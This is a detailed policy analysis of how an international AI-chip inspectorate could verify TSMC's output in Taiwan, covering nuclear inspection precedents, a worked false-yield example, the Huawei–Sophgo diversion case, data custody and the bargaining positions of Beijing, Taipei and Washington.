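The first declaration would list each plant, its chipmaking machines, the wafers in production, the finished chips in storage and the rejected dies awaiting destruction. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts nuclear inspection methods to chips and proposes that governments declare the machines as well as the chips, because an undeclared machine could make undeclared chips. Inspectors would then walk through each plant with its floor plans and look for rooms or production lines missing from the declaration.

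TECRO would then send monthly reports. Wafers take months to process, so inspectors would have to trace each batch rather than compare one month's wafers with the same month's chips.

The inspectorate would compare each report with records kept by others, such as memory makers' deliveries, server makers' receipts and the receiving governments' declarations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes adding a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip disappears, its last recorded holder is held responsible, so every company has a reason to be careful about who receives its chips. According to the paper, random audits along the chain should be enough, because anyone planning a frontier training run would have to divert a large number of chips.

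Visits to fabs would test whether the production figures were true. Baker suggests putting instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supply, monitoring purchases of materials, and watching the exits continuously. The last idea comes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors at the gates of former missile plants weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile, but did not let them enter the plants. Watching the exits would work less well at a fab, because a die is small enough to carry out in a pocket. It might be better to count wafers as they leave the fab for testing and packaging.

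Finished chips may stay at a packaging plant for only a few days, so an inspector could easily arrive too late to see them. Baker suggests that data centres and storage sites hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them on, as some nuclear plants do with their material. Packaging plants could do the same, though TSMC's customers would not welcome the delay. In estimating costs, Baker assumes that inspectors can check a fab's output without interrupting production. If they can't, the cost could be much higher.

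A dishonest operator can also deceive visiting inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites the case as an example of how people can fake on-site inspections. Inspectors should therefore choose for themselves which serial numbers to check, and only after they arrive.

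American investigators used both records and a visit when looking into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company they suspected of breaking export controls. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month they visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. But the investigation, which had begun in 2024, was still open in November 2026. Inspectors in Taiwan could also work alongside local officials, although they would need their own right of entry in case those officials were involved in the wrongdoing.

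### A false yield in figures

The figures in this example are illustrative. A fab processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, as in the earlier example, and 70% of the dies work. That gives 420,000 good dies, enough for 210,000 accelerators (AI processors) with two dies each if packaging ruins none.

Now suppose the plant reports a yield of 68.6%. Its declared output falls to 411,600 good dies, enough for 205,800 accelerators. The other 4,200 accelerators, 2% of the true total, never enter the accounts.

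If each of the 4,200 missing accelerators were as powerful as an H100, they would fill more than 260 clusters of 16, the largest size that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. They would be more dangerous in one building. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so 4,200 could reach it in about three days if the work divided perfectly among them. The researchers think that intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but that it is unclear whether the agencies could find one with 1,000, and a data centre with 4,200 would fall between those sizes.

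The wafer count would not help, because the plant really did process 10,000 wafers. The inspectorate would need a second record.

| Second record | When it would expose the false yield | When it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging output | An outside firm packages the extra dies and counts them honestly | TSMC packages them and falsifies both records, or the dies leave Taiwan unpackaged |
| Memory deliveries | The memory makers report supplying enough for all 210,000 accelerators | The buyer has memory from another source, or ordinary waste could explain the difference |
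| Export declarations | The exporter declares all 210,000 | Smugglers take the extra 4,200, or they stay in Taiwan |
| Rejected dies | Inspectors count 180,000, but the plant has declared 188,400 | Someone makes up the shortage with dead dies from elsewhere |

Memory deliveries are a useful check because SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American, so a cheat in Taiwan would need help from abroad to falsify them. If each accelerator used eight stacks of memory, the missing accelerators would need 33,600 stacks beyond those needed for the declared output. But a buyer who can obtain dies by deception may be able to obtain memory too. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei's best AI chips contained parts from Samsung and SK Hynix as well as TSMC.

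Rejected dies may be the best check on yield. Under the draft agreement, a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. If the Taiwan arrangement applied this rule to dies, TSMC would have to keep the rejected ones for inspectors to count.

A cheat could respond by leaving the 8,400 good dies in the scrap, labelled as dead, until the inspectors had gone. To catch this, inspectors could test a random sample. Baker gives a formula for the number of items to examine in each round:

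n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of finding at least one false item, M is the number of false items and N is the total number of items. With 8,400 good dies among 188,400, inspectors would need to test only 51 for a 90% chance of finding a good one, and 101 for a 99% chance. They would need a reliable test, and they would have to draw the dies from the whole store rather than from a box the plant had chosen.

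The same formula applies to chips in data centres. If 4,200 of 210,000 registered accelerators had left their declared locations, checking 114 serial numbers at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. But no number of serial checks would expose the false yield, because the extra accelerators were never on the register. Inspections of data centres therefore cannot replace inspections of fabs and packaging plants.

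### How Huawei obtained dies from TSMC

The best-known diversion of TSMC's chips involved a lying customer rather than a false yield. According to TechSpot, which cites a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, Huawei gave its design to Sophgo after American sanctions had cut it off from TSMC, and Sophgo presented the design to TSMC as its own.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), puts the orders at roughly $500 million of wafers in 2023 and 2024, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. The researcher Lennart Heim estimated that TSMC made almost 3 million dies of the design. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China* reports enough silicon for around a million two-die processors. Even the lower production estimate is nearly five times the output in the illustrative example.

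TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found the dies. It bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 card, according to Asia Times, and published its analysis of the Ascend 910B processor inside on 9 October 2024. The Japan Times (2024) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing and that TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department.

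According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the Financial Times instead reported that TSMC alerted American officials because it had received an order for a processor resembling the Ascend 910B. The two accounts are compatible, since TSMC may have become suspicious of the order only after TechInsights called. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says only that it told the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company or its products, and that it has been cooperating with their requests for information since then.

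TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Nover reports in *The US tells TSMC to cut off China* that the Commerce Department then ordered TSMC to stop shipping Chinese customers chips of seven nanometres or smaller that could power AI models, starting on 11 November 2024. The due diligence rule for foundries followed in January 2025. TSMC also dropped PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, after an internal investigation.

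That April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Such a fine would be unusually large. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) compares it with the $300 million that Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for shipping over $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei. Moolenaar still described the penalty as a possibility in August 2026.

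### What a foundry can know about its customer

TSMC knew who had placed the orders, what the dies looked like and how many wafers it had processed, but not who had really designed the dies or what would happen to them after delivery. TSMC says in its annual report that its position in the supply chain limits its view of who ultimately uses its chips, and that foundries may be unable to independently verify the performance on which many export controls depend.

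The company has an obvious interest in saying so while it is under investigation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* accepts that a foundry cannot tell from a design who first developed it, but argues that this order should have made TSMC suspicious. The die had tens of billions of transistors and must have been very expensive to develop, yet the order came from a little-known company affiliated with a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware. TSMC could not have proved from its own files that Huawei was behind the order, but it had good reason to ask more questions.

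The 2025 foundry rule was supposed to make foundries ask those questions, but its legal force is now uncertain. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), argued in July 2026 that this had removed the requirement that made the foundry rule effective. Moolenaar, a Republican, believes that TSMC and other foundries have kept following the foundry rule, but he too wanted the Commerce Department to confirm that it still applied. An inspectorate that relied on American vetting reports could lose them if policy in Washington changed.

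An inspectorate with all of TSMC's records in 2023 would have found that the wafer and die counts added up and the customer's name matched the order. Any discrepancy would have appeared in declarations from later in the supply chain. Millions of dies had gone to Sophgo, so somebody should have been declaring a very large number of Sophgo processors. If the declarations showed none, or showed Huawei processors with no recorded source of dies, inspectors would have had a reason to investigate.

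The inspectorate could also buy AI processors on the open market and take them apart, as TechInsights does, then compare the dies with reference images that TSMC kept under seal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors examine samples of chips partway through production to see whether they contain any control mechanisms that governments have agreed on. On the same visit, inspectors could check that the design on the wafer matched the declared one.

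Outside information would still be important. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. Governments that wanted to cheat built secret plants instead. The IAEA investigated such plants in four countries. Intelligence agencies supplied the main leads in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the IAEA had special powers from the Security Council. Huawei's dies came from the world's best-known chipmaker rather than a secret plant, but an outsider still made the discovery. A chip inspectorate should therefore have a procedure for receiving tips from companies, journalists and whistleblowers as well as governments.

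### Whether Chinese nationals could inspect plants in Taiwan

The arrangement outlined earlier would admit only the inspectorate's own staff. This would keep out officials sent by Beijing, but not Chinese citizens who worked for the inspectorate. An international body with China as a member could hardly refuse to employ Chinese citizens.

Taiwan's government would worry about inspectors from mainland China even if they were honest, because the Chinese government could pressure them or their families. Taiwan also requires people from the mainland to get special permission to enter, so it could refuse them entry whatever the inspectorate decided.

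The IAEA's rules for its inspectors offer a tactful solution. The Director General proposes each inspector to the government concerned, giving the person's name, nationality and grade. The government may object then or at any later time, and the Director General must propose someone else. If a government's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General may take the matter to the Board. The trilateral agreement adopts most of these rules, so Taipei presumably has the same right to object to individual inspectors.

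A similar clause would let Taipei turn down Chinese inspectors one at a time, without Beijing having to sign a text that banned its citizens. But if American inspectors went to Hsinchu and Chinese ones never did, Beijing would notice and have little reason to trust the results. A fairer understanding would be that neither American nor Chinese nationals inspect plants in Taiwan.

The inspectorate would then have fewer experts to choose from, and nationality is a poor guide to the risk of industrial espionage. TSMC might object more strongly to a South Korean engineer who had recently left Samsung than to an official from a country with no chip industry. The inspectorate could require staff to wait several years before inspecting a former employer's competitor. It could also bar them, for several years after an inspection, from joining a competitor of the company they inspected.

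China and the United States could still take part from outside Taiwan. Their experts could test the counting instruments before the inspectorate installed them and help choose which batches inspectors examined. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a few experts from each country check chip designs under strict security, in case governments have hidden a way around control mechanisms on the chip. If a Taiwan arrangement depended on such mechanisms, the design check would be the hardest check to run without Chinese experts, and the inspectorate might have to hold it in a secure room in a third country. If inspectors only needed to count chips, they could skip the design check, since they could recognize most AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory.

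### How much data would have to reach Beijing

The 2025 draft agreement would give Beijing everything the technical body received, so Taipei would need either an exception or a way to show inspectors a file without handing it over.

The draft's rules for training runs are a useful model. Inspectors can review a developer's code and data at the training facility, under supervision and with a log of what they open, but they cannot take away the data or any storage device. If the same rule covered TSMC's yield and order files, the technical body would receive the inspectors' findings but not the files. The arrangement should specify that reading a document in Hsinchu does not count as receiving it. Otherwise Beijing could argue that the inspectors must write down what they saw and hand it over.

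The IAEA also offers a precedent. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work, and its Board, on which China has a seat, ordinarily receives conclusions about a country rather than records from that country's nuclear plants.

**Full disclosure** would give both governments the wafer orders, yields, scrap figures and customers' names. It would provide the most proof, because Chinese analysts could repeat every calculation instead of relying on the inspectors. They could compare the 68.6% yield in the example with the plant's results from earlier months and ask why it had dropped. But a complete set of false records could still be consistent, so someone would still have to visit the plant. Taipei would almost certainly refuse, because it would be giving Chinese chipmakers a detailed account of how well TSMC's processes worked.

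Reporting **totals only** would protect those secrets but prove much less. In the example, Beijing would learn that Taiwan had made 205,800 accelerators and could compare this with the number members said they had received, but the missing 4,200 would appear in neither figure. Sophgo's name would not appear either, so nobody could ask where its processors had gone. Totals could expose careless reporting, or a government that declared fewer chips than Taiwan had sent it, but not a fab and a buyer that agreed to hide the same chips.

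**Access on site without copying** would let inspectors compare the wafer, test and scrap files and then count the rejected dies. They would have a good chance of finding the false yield. But no one else could repeat their work. China would have to trust inspectors it had not sent, and if they missed something, analysts elsewhere would have no files to check.

TSMC could reduce that last problem by keeping the original files in a sealed archive in Taiwan. To show that nobody had altered them, it could give the inspectorate a hash of each file. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. Scher and Thiergart suggest using hashes to record what an AI chip holds in its memory without revealing the contents, and much the same method would work for production records. If a dispute arose two years later, an arbitrator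 could open the archive, recalculate the hashes and check whether the files were the ones the inspectors had seen.

TSMC would have to add a long random code to each file before hashing it. A yield report contains only a few numbers, so a Chinese analyst with the hash might otherwise try every plausible yield until one matched. The hash would show only that the file had not changed since TSMC submitted it. If the plant had entered a false figure of 68.6% on the first day, the file would match its hash, so inspectors would still have to count the scrap.

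The best compromise is probably to divide the data. Chip counts and recipients' names would go to the inspectorate, and therefore to both governments, because members would need them to match Taiwan's deliveries to their own declarations. Yields, scrap records and wafer orders would stay in Taiwan, where inspectors could read them. Beijing would learn something about Nvidia's sales, but the countries that bought the chips would have to declare most of those chips anyway.

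## How Beijing, Taipei and Washington would respond

None of the three governments has said how it would treat an inspectorate that wanted TSMC's records. Any forecast is therefore an inference from what they say about other international bodies and how they have recently dealt with one another.

### Beijing's reasons to refuse or tolerate a channel

Beijing does not rule out every role for Taiwan in international bodies. In *‘Taiwan Independence’ Irreconcilable with Cross-Strait Peace and Stability*, Wang (2025), China's ambassador to Canada, blames Taiwan's exclusion on its governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). He says the party removed the "political foundation" for taking part by rejecting the one-China principle. This suggests that a Taipei government that accepted it could expect better treatment.

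Beijing refuses to talk to Lai Ching-te, Taiwan's president, and calls him a separatist, but it had to deal with his DPP government in 2026 because China was hosting APEC. Its foreign ministry said in November that Taiwan's representatives could attend "as normal" if they followed the one-China principle and APEC's existing understandings (AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'*, 2026). The two sides held 17 rounds of talks about the arrangements, and more than 400 Taiwanese representatives travelled to China during the year (Webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings*, 2026). They included the labour minister, whose trip to Nanjing in September was the first at ministerial level under Lai (The Straits Times' *Taiwan minister makes rare trip to China for APEC event*, 2026).

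That same month China kept Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, out of an APEC meeting in Guangzhou, citing political reasons. Kung's ministry would carry out TECRO's duties under the arrangement outlined earlier. Taipei would be wise to insist that none of those duties depend on attending a meeting in China.

Beijing would have three main reasons to refuse a channel for chip data. First, it would set a precedent. Taipei would be making promises in its own right to a body that Beijing had helped to found, and could then ask the chemical weapons inspectorate for the same arrangement. Second, Beijing would distrust any data that the United States had held first. It already sees Taiwan's chip policy as serving Washington. When Taipei blacklisted Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that complying with American demands would ruin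 Taiwan's interests, IntelliNews reports. Third, a full count of chips could expose Chinese buyers such as Sophgo.

Beijing's main reason to tolerate a channel is that American companies get most of their AI chips from TSMC. If the United States declared too few data centres, a Taiwanese count of those chips would be China's best independent evidence of the omission. Beijing put up with nuclear inspections in Taiwan partly because it feared a Taiwanese bomb, and it may come to fear a hidden American AI cluster at least as much. President Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he also told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan.

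Beijing would probably reject any document that it had to sign alongside Taipei. It might tolerate one that it did not have to sign, if the document used an existing international body's name for Taiwan and Beijing received the data as soon as Washington did.

### Why Beijing's signature matters more than in 1971

The trilateral agreement did not require Beijing's permission, and the inspections were routine by the time Beijing joined the IAEA in 1984. To stop them, Beijing would have had to win a majority on the Board and explain why Taiwan's reactors needed less scrutiny. It was much easier to call the agreement void and let the inspections continue.

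Washington would have little reason to accept limits under an AI agreement that left out China, its main rival in AI. Beijing would therefore take part in the negotiations from the first draft. It could not dismiss a clause on Taiwan as an illegal act by others, because it would have signed the treaty containing it. Beijing's consent would make the channel more secure than the nuclear one has ever been, but needing that consent would also make the channel much harder to set up.

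Negotiators could help by not naming Taiwan in the founding treaty that Beijing signs. The treaty could let the inspectorate make arrangements with any authority that controls a plant making AI chips, and state that such arrangements imply nothing about status. The Pacific tuna convention, to which China belongs, takes a similar approach. It has general rules for fishing entities, and Taiwan accepted them in a separate document that China did not sign.

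The inspectorate's council would still have to approve the Taiwan arrangement, by consensus if the inspectorate followed the draft by Scher and colleagues. Consensus normally requires only that no member objects, so China could let the arrangement pass by staying silent. It seems to have done something similar in 1998, when the IAEA extended its access in Taiwan although China had a seat on the Board. But Taiwan's reactors were less valuable than TSMC, and Beijing would know how much the other side valued its silence. It would probably want something in return, perhaps looser American controls on chip exports.

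### What Taipei would gain and fear

Taiwan already uses its chip industry to win international support. Blanchard and Lee report for Reuters that officials at a September 2026 trade show in Taipei presented the island as a democratic and reliable supplier for the AI industry. An agreement with an AI inspectorate would turn that commercial importance into a formal international role, which Taiwan rarely gets.

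Lai's government would want the role on equal terms. Before the APEC summit, Lai said Taiwan was taking part on an "equal basis", and his spokesperson, Karen Kuo, said no member should use unilateral political conditions to interfere with another's participation. By that standard, the arrangement outlined earlier gives Taipei too little, because Taiwan would report every chip it made and learn almost nothing about China's data centres. Taipei would probably ask to see other members' declarations, especially China's. It could cite the IAEA, which sends Taipei a copy of the American nuclear inventory as well as its own.

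Taipei's greatest worry would be opening TSMC to a body in which Beijing has a vote. Keeping data on yields and wafer orders in Taiwan would protect the company's trade secrets, but inspectors would also handle floor plans, stock levels and lists of which plants do which work, all of which a military planner could use. Taipei would want the floor plans to stay in Taiwan too, and the monthly reports to give totals for the whole island rather than for each plant.

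Many people in Taiwan also believe that the chip industry helps to deter an attack. They call it the "sacred mountain protecting the country", as Taipei Times noted in a January 2026 report on the tariff deal with Washington. The theory is that China and the United States both need the chips so much that China would not risk destroying the plants and the United States would not let China take them.

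The theory that the world's need for TSMC helps protect Taiwan from attack is hard to test, because nobody outside Beijing knows what has prevented an attack so far, and China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed. If the theory is right, counting chips would do little harm, since the world would need TSMC just as much afterwards. A limit on making AI chips would be riskier for Taiwan because it could reduce that need.

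Moving production abroad probably does more to reduce it. TSMC is investing $265 billion in Arizona, and Washington is pressing for more. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said in January that the tariff deal was not "supply-chain relocation". But Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the packaging company ASE, said at the September trade show that he didn't think companies had a choice about manufacturing abroad.

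### The DPP, the Kuomintang and the November elections

Lai would almost certainly need the consent of the legislature to approve an arrangement, and his party, the DPP, lacks a majority there. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), can outvote the DPP with the help of the smaller Taiwan People's Party.

The local elections of 28 November 2026 strengthened Lai but did not change those numbers. The DPP won 10 of the 22 posts of mayor or county magistrate, up from five in 2022, while the KMT won 11 and an independent won one. The DPP also got more votes than the KMT, 48.0% to 46.9%. The election commission confirmed the winners on 4 December, though courts had ordered or begun recounts in two very close races, according to Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026).

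The Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan’s Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026) cautions that local issues decided most races. It expects Lai to seek closer ties with the United States without antagonising Beijing or pursuing a breakthrough with it. A three-party agreement with AIT would suit that policy well.

The KMT favours closer ties with China (Wu, 2026, *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*). It was in power when Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly with Beijing's consent, and a KMT president might find it easier to get Taiwan into an AI inspectorate as "Chinese Taipei". The KMT could hardly oppose a three-party agreement on principle, since a KMT government signed the nuclear one. But it might well object to giving American officials so much access to TSMC.

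The KMT would also have to avoid seeming too accommodating to Beijing. Its chair, Cheng Li-wun, is outspokenly pro-China and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the most unpopular major politician in Taiwan. Many KMT candidates kept their distance from her during the campaign. Legislators who face voters in 2028 would not want to defend having helped Beijing see TSMC's books.

Beijing offered Lai nothing new after the vote. Zhang Han, a spokesperson for its Taiwan Affairs Office, said no change in Taiwan's politics could alter the direction of cross-strait relations, and Beijing would continue to uphold the one-China principle and the 1992 consensus (Xinhua's *People across Taiwan Strait share aspiration for exchanges, cooperation*, 2026). Taiwan's next presidential election is in 2028, so an arrangement signed in 2027 might soon have to survive a change of government. The arrangement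 should not mention the 1992 consensus, which proved too fragile a basis for Taiwan's access to the World Health Assembly.

### Washington's assurances and its dealings with Beijing

American officials say their policy on Taiwan has not changed. In June 2026 the diplomat Michael DeSombre said Trump supported the "Six Assurances" that Washington gave Taipei in 1982. Trump had appeared to depart from them after meeting Xi in Beijing, according to *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* (Sim, 2026). In September David Perdue, the ambassador to China, also denied any change, including to the Taiwan Relations Act (The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*).

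Washington's conduct is less reassuring to Taipei. A $14 billion arms package was still on hold in late September, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). Analysts thought Washington might delay it further because Trump and Xi were due to meet twice more that year (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings*, 2026). By China's account, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". The United States has long said this, but Beijing would like it to go further and say that it opposes independence.

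Two of the Six Assurances would matter in talks about an AI inspectorate. Washington said it would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing or press Taipei to negotiate with Beijing. American and Chinese diplomats would strain both assurances if they settled between themselves how inspectors would enter TSMC's plants and presented Taipei with the result. Taipei would probably demand a written promise that the United States would accept no terms for Taiwan without TECRO's signature.

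The United States would also want to keep control of chip data. Foundries already send it reports under its export rules, and Beijing does not see them. An inspectorate would end part of that advantage and show Beijing how many chips American companies were buying. In return, Washington would get help in tracing chips smuggled to China. It would probably ask to keep deliveries to its armed forces and intelligence agencies out of the count. This could become the hardest dispute, because China would especially want the count to reveal secret government data centres.

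Washington does not currently want an inspectorate. It looks harder to persuade about inspections than Beijing, although Beijing may be harder to persuade about Taiwan. In November Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two governments have agreed to much more modest steps. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In Shenzhen they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*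 (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

### How each would bargain over the legal form

A **three-party agreement** would give Taipei a signature, legal protection and American backing, which is most of what it wants. Washington would keep a formal place in Taiwan's chip affairs and could recover its own inspection rights if the inspectorate failed. Beijing would get a credible count, but it would resent seeing the United States confirmed as Taiwan's guarantor and might demand that AIT's name be removed from the text. The drafters could then split the arrangement into two agreements, one between TECRO and the inspectorate and one between TECRO and AIT. Taipei would lose little as long as both took effect on the same day.

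**Membership as a non-state entity** would give Taipei greater standing and a claim to see everyone's declarations, so Beijing would resist it. Any Chinese offer would probably resemble the APEC terms, with the name "Chinese Taipei" and a bar on certain senior officials. US law would let Washington support membership if the treaty did not require statehood, but Washington might not risk much goodwill in Beijing to get it. The prospects look poor while Lai is president.

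A **declaration and an exchange of letters** would require the least of all three governments. Beijing could ignore letters between an inspectorate's staff and a Taiwanese ministry, as it apparently did in 1998. Taipei would gain little prestige but could end the arrangement if it went badly. Washington would have no formal role, so it would probably ask Taipei privately for copies. This is the most likely first step, even if all three governments expected to replace it.

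Beijing might prefer a contract with TSMC, because it could describe the other party as a company in China's Taiwan region and avoid dealing with Taipei. Taipei would object for the same reason, and would at least demand that its economics ministry approve the contract. TSMC would want protection from customers' lawsuits, and Washington would want to know what the company was sending.

**Transmission by Washington** would leave the United States in full control of the data. Taipei would feel fairly safe about TSMC's secrets but would gain no standing, and its reports could be used as leverage in negotiations it had no part in. Beijing would almost certainly demand inspections as well. **Submission through Beijing** would satisfy only Beijing. Taipei would refuse, and Washington could hardly press it to agree without breaking its 1982 assurances.

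### Bargaining over names and custody

The three governments need not agree on one name for every purpose. The IAEA's reports use a different name for Taiwan from the one in the trilateral agreement, and the inspections continue. An AI arrangement could use Taiwan's WTO name in the legal text and "Chinese Taipei" in everyday documents. Routine reports could avoid naming Taiwan by numbering every plant in the world and listing chips by plant number. Using "Taiwan, Province of China" would be much riskier, since Taiwan stayed away from a WTO conference in March 2026 because visas used that name.

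Procedure can cause as much trouble as a name. Taipei complained that China had sent Taiwan's APEC invitation by email instead of by letter, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026). Taipei had wanted a Chinese official to deliver the invitation in person, as one did in 2014. A member of Taiwan's delegation later called China's conduct a special case that set no precedent (SETN's *新聞幕後／爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例*, 2026). The negotiators should therefore settle in advance who writes to whom. The simplest rule would be for the inspectorate's staff to write directly to TECRO, without involving any member government.

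Each government wants an arrangement for custody of the data that another would find unacceptable. Washington wants to see the data first, Beijing wants to see all of it, and Taipei wants to decide what leaves the island. TECRO could send the agreed counts to the inspectorate, which would release them to Washington and Beijing at the same time so that neither could edit what the other saw. The United States would still know more than China through its own export controls, so Beijing would have to accept knowing more than it does now but less than Washington.

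### A boycott over names

If the inspectorate's annual report called the island "Taiwan, Province of China" and Taipei stopped attending meetings in protest, the channel should easily keep working, since the monthly reports and visits would not depend on attendance.

Taipei might go further and hold back the reports. During a 2025 dispute with South Africa over the location of its mission there, it restricted chip exports to the country, then reversed the decision 48 hours later, IntelliNews reports. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors but was prepared to respond if others harmed its interests. An annex listing the permitted names would help, because Taipei could take a breach to arbitration and keep reporting in the meantime.

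Beijing could boycott the council instead. If the council needed China present to reach consensus, a boycott would stop it from making new decisions. Visits to Hsinchu would then continue only if the council had already approved the schedule, so a schedule covering several years would be safer than an annual one.

### A blockade

In a blockade, Chinese forces would stop ships and aircraft from reaching Taiwan. Replacement inspectors could not arrive, and those already there might want to leave.

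The count would still be usable at first, because finished chips could not easily leave Taiwan either. They would pile up at the packaging plants, where any inspectors who stayed could count them. The stock of imported parts would also limit production. As an illustration, if inspectors had found 1.6 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan on their last visit, and each accelerator needed eight, the plants could finish at most 200,000 more accelerators, plus any that used memory made on the island. Taiwan also imports nearly all its fuel, so a long blockade would probably shut the fabs down.

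China might begin with a milder step, such as having its coast guard search cargo ships. If it seized a shipment of AI chips, the usual chain-of-custody rule would make the last recorded owner responsible for them, so Taiwan or its customer would have to account for chips that China had taken. The arrangement should instead make the government whose forces seized the chips responsible for them.

The fallback in the outline would also need to change, because it brings in American inspectors and the outside auditor at the same time. American officials counting chips in Hsinchu during a blockade would look to Beijing like intervention. It would be better for the auditor to take over first, with staff who already live in Taiwan. AIT's rights could return only if the auditor could not work.

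### A war that stops inspections

A war would end visits to the fabs, and probably most production too, since the plants need a constant supply of foreign parts and chemicals. The AI agreement might not last much longer. If the United States and China were fighting, neither would want to limit a technology that could help it win.

If the agreement survived, the inspectorate would first have to deal with chips it could no longer find. Nobody could certify the destruction of chips buried in a bombed warehouse, so under the 2025 draft they would still count as working. The inspectorate would need a separate category for chips lost in the fighting and a plan to search for them afterwards. Otherwise a government could steal chips and report them destroyed.

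China might also capture plants intact. As a member, it would have to declare them, and would surely declare them as Chinese. Other members might reject those declarations for fear of endorsing the conquest. The IAEA faced a similar problem in Ukraine, where it stationed a team at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in September 2022, six months after Russian forces seized it. The agency continued to treat the plant as Ukrainian. A chip arrangement could state that a plant remains on the inventory regardless of who controls it, and that inspecting it implies no view about who owns the territory.

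### Early signs of trouble

Chinese military flights would be a poor warning sign because they are so common. According to Wu, Taiwan's defence ministry reported about 33 sorties towards the island between the Friday and Saturday of the November elections, and the vote went ahead. Changes in paperwork, shipping and diplomatic wording would probably be more informative. The signs below are inferences from the cases above.

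| Sign | What it might mean | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| China asks the inspectorate to send its letters to Taipei through Beijing | Beijing wants to turn its tolerance into a veto | Keep writing directly to TECRO |
| China delays approval of the next inspection schedule | Visits may lapse without a formal decision to end them | Extend the current schedule before it expires |
| Washington asks to see Taiwan's reports before the inspectorate does | Beijing may stop trusting the figures | Release the data to both governments together |
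| Washington says it "opposes" Taiwan's independence, or negotiates inspection terms without TECRO | Taipei may fear a deal at its expense and harden its demands | Confirm in writing that no terms change without TECRO's consent |
| TECRO's reports arrive late after a quarrel over a name | Taipei may be using the data as leverage | Send the quarrel to arbitration and continue visits |
| China's coast guard searches cargo ships, or insurers stop covering voyages to Taiwan | A blockade may be near | Count all chips and memory at once, and ask the auditor's staff to remain in Taiwan |
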